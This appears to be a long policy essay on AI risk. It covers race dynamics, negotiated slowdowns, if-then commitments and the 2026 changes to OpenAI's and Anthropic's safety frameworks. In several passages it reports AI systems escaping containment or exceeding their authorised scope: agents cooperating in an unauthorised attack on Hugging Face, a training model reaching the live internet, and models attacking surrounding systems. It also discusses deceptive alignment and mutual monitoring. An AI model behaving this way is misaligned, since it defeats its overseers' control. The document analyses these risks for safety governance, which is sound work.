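Lead time reduces risk only if developers use it for safety work. In Lifland's estimates, Plan C takes only about five weeks longer than Plan D but has 15 percentage points less risk. Plan A takes almost five years longer than Plan C and lowers risk by another 32 points. The first weeks may be the most valuable, but the plans also differ in how much work safety researchers do, from about 200 person-years in Plan D to a million in Plan A.

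The nearest rival limits how long a leader can pause. A company that is nine months ahead of Chinese developers but two months ahead of another American company can pause for only two months before it loses first place. Regulation that slows both American companies would let them pause for more of the nine months, which is why AI 2040 treats domestic regulation as a separate plan. Additional rivals also make it more likely that at least one will be reckless. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten.

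Automated AI research shortens the time people have to react. In AI 2040's account of Plan D, AI speeds up AI software research 5-fold by early 2030, 250-fold by the end of that year and 10,000-fold by early 2031. At 250 times today's pace, a month would contain about 21 years of progress. A one-month lead would then be an enormous technical lead, but people would still have only a month to check anything. AI could also speed up safety research if people could trust its results.

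In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes automated research as a process in which misalignment either grows or shrinks as AI systems help build their successors. For example, if misalignment grew by 10% with each generation, it would be almost seven times as large after 20 generations, while if it shrank by 10% each time, only about an eighth would remain. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink if they invest enough. Faster research brings the twentieth generation sooner and leaves less time to notice whether misalignment is growing or shrinking.

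Measurements of research automation are incomplete. Kokotajlo points to the rapid growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, but the newest systems exceed the range that METR's test can measure. Testifying to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, he cited estimates that the leading developers spend about half their computing power on AI research and development, and proposed reducing this to around 10%. That share indicates how much effort companies are putting into AI research, but not how much of the research AI does by itself.

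A developer can also lose its lead suddenly if a rival steals its model. Even without theft, rivals can train models on a stronger model's answers or copy algorithms that leak. The AI Futures Project therefore expects that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones. This weakens the common objection that any American slowdown would give China the lead, though it doesn't show how much Chinese developers would slow down.

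*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) describes a defence against theft in which data centres have connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. At ten kilobytes per second, a ten-terabyte model would take about 32 years to copy. But that connection could carry the text of only a few dozen conversations at once, so the defence would suit a research site much better than one that serves millions of customers.

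### Why Kokotajlo expects a race to end badly

Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks AI systems will more likely than not escape human control if developers keep racing. He explains why in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an August 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. His median forecast is that AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2028. After that, he expects progress to be too fast, and the systems' work too complex, for people to follow.

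His main argument is that failures may stay hidden. Developers usually fix software by watching it fail and trying again, but a misaligned AI system that understands its situation could behave well until it no longer needs to, and by then it might be too late to correct. He also expects delays to add up. Developers may go through several new techniques on the way to superintelligence, each with many training runs, and may have to stop and redo some of those runs. Safety measures can also slow training by using extra computing power.

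Kokotajlo adds that hard problems almost never take only three months to solve. This is a weaker argument, because no earlier field of research had a huge AI workforce. He accepts that a billion aligned AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, might solve alignment in a few years, but doubts that people alone could do it in ten. His pessimism about a race therefore depends on whether developers can build trustworthy AI researchers before they build systems good at deception.

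He considers the Hugging Face attack a real loss of control. The attack is good evidence that developers can't reliably contain current agents, but it gives little support to the argument about hidden failures, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

### A negotiated slowdown

In *AI 2040*, Plan A delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China reach a deal in 2029, most other countries join, and the deal rests on four principles:

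- Buy time by preventing AI research from accelerating out of control.
- Publish almost all research on how companies train AI, while keeping customers' use private.
- Let companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
- Keep progress reversible, so that a collapse of the deal does not start a faster race.

In 2035, AI matches the best human experts in every field, and developers stop making it more capable. AI systems from different companies monitor one another while they work on alignment, inside data centres designed to contain them even if they are misaligned. The pause can continue until alignment is solved.

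Neither country trusts the other, so each sends inspectors. Kokotajlo says about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that monitoring devices might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. Alexander, who helped write the scenario, reports the team's estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the untraced chips.

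That decade depends on how quickly algorithms improve. The hidden 1.5% of chips would have to do about 67 times as much to match the original total. If better algorithms doubled what a chip could do every two years, this would take about 12 years. If they doubled it every eight months, it would take about four. Plan A tries to limit the problem by steering developers away from new algorithms, which a government can't recall, and towards bigger data centres, which it can switch off.

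Kokotajlo estimates roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he and his co-authors put the chance that something like the plan happens at 5% to 20%. Hamamoto, who rechecked their estimates in October, puts it at 3% to 15%.

### How slowing down could raise the risk

A slowdown can increase the risk of catastrophe if only careful developers take part. In a hypothetical example, a careful company has a 90% chance of building superintelligence first, and a careless one has a 10% chance. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if the careful company wins and 50% if the careless one does, so the overall risk is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 23%. By slowing down, the careful company halves the risk from its own system to 10%, but its chance of winning falls to 60%. The overall risk therefore rises to 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26%.

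An agreement that binds both companies avoids this problem but can create others. Barak points out that a pause in training new models could make companies compete harder to sell the models they already have, as each tries to win customers before the pause ends. Countries could race to do research just short of what the agreement bans. A pause could also protect the current leaders from competition, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty preserved the advantage of countries that already had nuclear weapons. Inspectors might struggle to tell safety research from work on more capable AI, and cheats might disguise training as ordinary use. Inspections intrusive enough to catch them could give the inspectors dangerous power.

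Barak still thinks a verified pause should be an option, mainly because it could give safety research time to catch up. He was pleasantly surprised that Plan A spreads power through open research and wider access. Plan B concentrates power by merging the main American AI companies' work into one project under the president.

Another danger is that a deal collapses after the world has built many more chips. Kokotajlo says a new race could then start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as the old one. Plan A proposes building new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its homeland. Both governments would have to put their most valuable equipment within each other's reach, which seems one of the least likely parts of the plan.

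Whether a deal is worth the gamble depends on how dangerous a race would be. Suppose the risk is 75% with a race, 20% with a deal that lasts and 85% with a deal that collapses. A deal is then safer than a race if its chance of collapsing is below about 85%. For someone who estimates the same three risks at 10%, 3% and 20%, a deal is safer only if that chance is below about 41%.

Delay also exposes people to other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Partly because of these dangers, and partly because arms control agreements have a poor record, Alexander thinks a slowdown should achieve its aims within a few decades at most. If the other dangers add one percentage point of risk per decade, they barely change the comparison for Lifland, who thinks takeover risk is 47 points lower under Plan A than in a race. But they would cancel the whole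 benefit for somebody who thinks a decade's delay cuts AI risk from 2% to 1%.

### If extra time changes little

Some people think developers can probably manage the risk without a long slowdown. Barak thinks AI will more likely than not turn out well, partly because he considers current misalignment "bounded". When a model fails at a task, it may cheat or ignore common-sense limits, but it doesn't usually pretend to work on the task while pursuing an unrelated goal. If that remains true, models won't have a secret goal in common, so developers can use them to monitor one another. Adding monitors would then catch more bad actions, unless all the monitors have the same flaws.

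The Hugging Face attack partly fits this account, because the agents were trying to do well on their test. But hundreds of them cooperated on something nobody had authorised, which shows that dangerous cooperation doesn't require a secret long-term plan. Those agents had similar tasks, so the case doesn't show whether a monitor with different instructions would have joined them. Barak accepts that more capable models may start to scheme, and wants developers to look for signs of it throughout training.

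*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* makes the more modest claim that humanity has a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding a takeover even with very little further effort. This is compatible with a high risk, since the 25% chance Lifland gives of avoiding a takeover under Plan D is also nontrivial.

At the other extreme, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement gives a 98% chance of extinction or loss of control if AI research continues in anything like its present form. The commenter expects researchers to discover an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Tracking large data centres wouldn't prevent that, and Plan A's open publication would spread the discovery. The commenter would therefore make it a serious crime to share advanced AI knowledge outside a group of vetted researchers, with American and Chinese officials present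 in each other's laboratories. Another commenter objects that both governments would then know the algorithm and could each use it secretly.

*Plan A* says an indefinite halt might be better than its own proposal. Its main concern is that a halt would collapse within about a decade, and that alignment research would have made less progress in the meantime without more capable AI to study. According to a summary, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, describes four paths that countries might take and argues that they can avoid catastrophe only by cooperating to build an "off switch" for dangerous AI development. The choice between a slowdown and a halt depends mostly on how hard alignment is and how long an agreement between rivals can last.

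### Many smaller failures at once

Most of these estimates concern AI systems taking over, but Barak guesses that if AI turns out very badly, the cause will be what he calls a "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine. He thinks this is more likely than a catastrophe caused solely by misuse, loss of control, a few people seizing power, or authoritarian countries becoming dominant.

The share of very bad outcomes that come from a hot mess doesn't tell us how dangerous a hot mess would be. Suppose the chance of a very bad outcome is 10%, and 60% of those outcomes come from a hot mess. The chance of a hot mess that ends very badly is then 6%. If a quarter of all futures are hot messes, the risk within them is 6% / 25% = 24%, so most still avoid a very bad outcome.

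In Barak's example, people blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows the construction of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government panics and stops the public release of new models. Only AI companies and national security agencies can now use the best systems. Rumours about those systems frighten China into starting its own secret programme. Eventually one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

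Public anger, unequal access to computing power and fear among nuclear powers are risk factors here, though none appears in Carlsmith's chain or in the table of plans. Many people support two of the steps in the story, slower construction and restricted access, for safety reasons. Restricting access could reduce the risk of misuse while raising the risk of war or of a small group seizing power, so an analyst who measures only one of those harms could recommend the wrong policy.

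Lifland gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover but only a 42% chance of leading to a great future. If a great future requires avoiding a takeover, then looking only at takeover risk misses a 30% chance that people keep control of AI but don't reach a great future.

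## Turning conditions into thresholds and commitments

Kokotajlo puts the risk of an AI takeover in a race twice as high as Greenblatt does, but they can still agree on what a developer should do with a model that can break into well-defended computer systems by itself. An if-then commitment is a rule for such cases. If a model has a specified capability, its developer must stop releasing or developing it unless specified safeguards are in place.

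Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on if-then commitments in 2023, explained them to a wider audience in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and many colleagues also recommended them in *Science*, according to *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published policies of this kind, and 16 companies had promised to follow.

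### Who could agree to such a rule

Karnofsky presents these rules as a compromise. People who expect a dangerous capability soon will expect the rules to bring in safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive will expect them to require little more than some testing.

To see how far the compromise extends, suppose that safeguards cost $5 billion and would eliminate the risk, that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and that there is no risk without the capability.

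| Analyst | Chance the capability arrives | Risk if it arrives without safeguards | Headline probability without safeguards | Expected saving from safeguards if it arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 2% | 1.6% | $20 billion |
| B | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | $20 billion |
| C | 80% | 0.125% | 0.1% | $1.25 billion |

A and B should both accept the rule, even though A's headline probability is 16 times B's. C has the same headline probability as B but should reject the rule, because the safeguards would cost four times what C expects them to save. People who disagree about whether a capability will arrive can therefore agree on an if-then commitment, but not if they disagree about how dangerous the capability would be.

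That is a serious limitation, because the worried experts and sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration disagreed mainly about the second question. Agreement may still be possible where even the sceptics estimate a conditional risk high enough to justify the cost.

### What the rule needs

A commitment of this kind can reduce risk only if it has four things:

- A condition that people can observe. Karnofsky suggests a model that could advise a malicious person with a college education but no specialist experience. The condition holds if that person, with perhaps $50,000 and six months, would have more than a 10% chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.
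- A test that gives warning before the danger arrives.
- A response that lowers the risk. In this example, users must be unable to get the advice out of the model, and terrorists must be very unlikely to steal it.
- Someone who can enforce the rule against a developer that would rather carry on.

Nobody can run the ideal test of Karnofsky's condition, which would involve novices making real weapons. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but a model that passes may still be far from it, as suggested by the virology test that o3 passed years early.

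Developers also need time to respond. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80, scores rise by 5 points a month, and safeguards take six months to build. Developers then have to start building them at a score of 50. If scores rise by 10 points a month, developers have to start at 20, when the danger will look remote to almost everyone.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical capability thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

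On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the designation formal on 1 September, and the company began releasing the model two days later.

| What the 2025 framework called for | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | Announced on 18 August that it would change the framework |
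| Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused some work from 7 August, continued other training under stricter controls, and restarted its largest run on 28 August |
| Reduce the risk sufficiently during development and before release | Judged on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release |

Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began on 7 August, continuing to train Astra looks like a breach, unless the controls OpenAI adopted that day count as the missing standard. If it began on 1 September, OpenAI had already decided that its safeguards were good enough, so the commitment did not require a halt. But the rule would then constrain companies very little, because a company could wait to designate a model until its safeguards were ready.

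The condition worked fairly well. OpenAI applied the 2025 definition without loosening it, and had good evidence that Astra met it. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a newer test from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

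OpenAI had little warning that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It had released its first model treated as High only in February, and it reached its conclusion about Astra the night before the August announcement, after a few days of results. Some of its internal work with Astra did not yet meet the stricter controls. A threshold that requires safeguards during development needs a test that predicts what a model will be able to do, in addition to one that measures a model the company already has.

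There is some evidence that the response lowered the risk. OpenAI reports that Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker would still have a 59% chance of at least one success in ten tries if each try were independent, though OpenAI has other defences, such as classifiers and limits on who can use the advanced features. In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. That result may not hold in other settings, because Astra made more unsanctioned attacks than earlier models in AISI's supply-chain tests.

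OpenAI alone enforces the framework. A group of its staff recommends what to do, its leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of its board oversees them.

### A pause that no threshold demanded

Later that month, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported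 that Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Both decisions were responses to how models behaved and whether OpenAI could contain them, not to a model crossing a new capability threshold. The 2025 framework calls for a review when safeguards don't work as expected but does not specify a pause, so OpenAI did more than its published rule required. This is an encouraging sign of the company's judgment in 2026, but outsiders could not have used the framework to predict the pause or insist on it.

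OpenAI has since tried to make such decisions more routine. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers should have to document why a major reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful actions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release.

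An if-then commitment lets work continue unless a test finds a dangerous capability, while a safety case requirement stops work unless the developer can show that it is safe to continue. The difference matters most when tests are poor, because a missed danger leads to release under an if-then commitment but to delay under a safety case requirement. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that AI can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

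### Anthropic's thresholds and its rivals

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached one of the company's chemical and biological thresholds but not the next, which concerns novel weapons. OpenAI's Critical level similarly covers helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. It is harder to show that a model hasn't reached a threshold than to show that it has. Karnofsky accepts that testers will probably never be able to rule out a capability completely, because better prompting or new tools might reveal it later.

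A threshold therefore depends partly on how much doubt the developer tolerates. If evaluators see a 20% chance that a model has crossed a capability threshold, a company that acts only on proof won't add safeguards, but a company that acts unless it can rule the capability out will. OpenAI took the second, more cautious approach with Astra in August.

Anthropic has also changed what happens when safeguards are missing. Its 2024 policy committed it to pause development and deployment whenever necessary. Under Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, in force since February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

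One argument for this is that a careful company that slows down alone may let a careless one win. Karnofsky had suggested that early voluntary commitments include "escape clauses" for that situation. But with this change, Anthropic would pause only if a model crossed a threshold while the company held a significant lead. If it had a 30% chance of holding that lead when a model crossed a threshold, the commitment would lead to a pause less than a third of the time. It would not lead to a pause in the closest races, when developers have the least time for safety work. Two equally advanced companies with the same clause would both continue, even if each would gladly have paused alongside the other.

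OpenAI's clause is narrower. It may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. That last test is easier to pass once the world is dangerous. If a rival's model has added 5 percentage points of risk, a second unprotected model might add only half a point, and every later developer could make the same argument about its own model.

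Common rules would remove the need for such clauses. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed that all leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause. The proposal builds on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

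OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. According to TechCrunch, Pachocki accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. A rival or regulator therefore could not yet check whether this condition holds, and OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits.

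Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed legislation on the pace of AI development a few hours earlier. His company had delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, whose risks it classes as systemic. A Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it should meet those duties. Jackson and colleagues report that the Code requires signatories to both estimate and model systemic risks. These companies therefore have to work out how a model could lead to harm, as well as what it can do.

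The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which methods qualify, partly because researchers have not solved the technical problems and partly because nobody has settled who should build and check the models. Leaving the method open lets the duty become stricter as methods improve, without anyone rewriting the Code, but it also makes it hard for a regulator to show that a particular method falls short. One company could report expected losses in dollars, another the probability of exceeding a limit, and a third a broad band, and the regulator would struggle to compare them.

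Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators decide in advance how much risk is tolerable and require developers to model specific scenarios, including the links between their steps. Independent experts would audit the results before regulators compared them with the limits. This would add an outside enforcer and express the threshold as a level of risk, though governments would still have to choose the level.

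For now, capability thresholds remain central to how OpenAI responds to the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit the Code and California's AI transparency law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the Code and has placeholders for companies to fill in.

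### Capability is not the same as risk

Touzet and colleagues object that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves. Better DNA screening, for example, would reduce the risk of bioterrorism even if AI capabilities stayed the same. A fixed capability threshold would then be stricter than necessary. If screening got worse, the same threshold would be too lax.

OpenAI's framework partly answers this. Once a model crosses a threshold, staff must report how harm could occur, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. Capability is also a practical trigger because developers can test it before anyone attempts an attack. Capability is less useful for deciding when safeguards are good enough. The framework requires only that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, says nobody can tell what level of assurance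 would suffice. The original 2023 framework had a clearer standard: OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. OpenAI removed the "medium" level in 2025.

A threshold can also miss dangerous behaviour below it. OpenAI had not designated any of the models that attacked Hugging Face as Critical.

### Rules that change when models reach them

A developer can escape a commitment by rewriting it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds. This and Anthropic's change to its pausing rule both raise the suspicion that developers rewrite commitments to avoid keeping them.

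Developers say in their defence that they wrote these rules for systems nobody had seen. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) argues that recent progress calls for extending the framework into a broader approach, and describes new controls, including monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Karnofsky had warned that early commitments were prototypes and might look misguided within a year or two. Revision alone is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. A company's refusal to say whether its newest model would have been allowed under the old rule would be stronger evidence.

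*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes holding companies to rules people might have written in 2020, such as a rule to pause if AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to be aligned. The post argues that models have now done these things or come close, so companies should pause. But if a condition is met and no disaster follows, the condition may have been a poor indicator, or it may have been a real warning that people got used to. Writing down why each condition matters before any model meets it would make it easier to tell these cases apart.

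### Changes too gradual to cross a line

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* describes the removal of the Low and Medium levels as a loss, because they had helped readers follow a model's progress towards danger. OpenAI replies that those levels did not affect how it carried out the framework.

Its biological threshold does guard against one kind of gradual change, because it compares each model's help with the tools available in 2021. Suppose each new model raises novices' success rate by 2 percentage points. No model would cross a 5-point threshold if testers compared it with the previous model, but the third would cross it if they compared it with the 2021 tools.

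Harm that accumulates slowly is harder to cover with thresholds and commitments. OpenAI tracks only risks whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which leaves out much of the gradual disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. Karnofsky agrees that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than risks that build up through many small incidents. For gradual risks, he suggests watching for dangerous trends and reacting to them.
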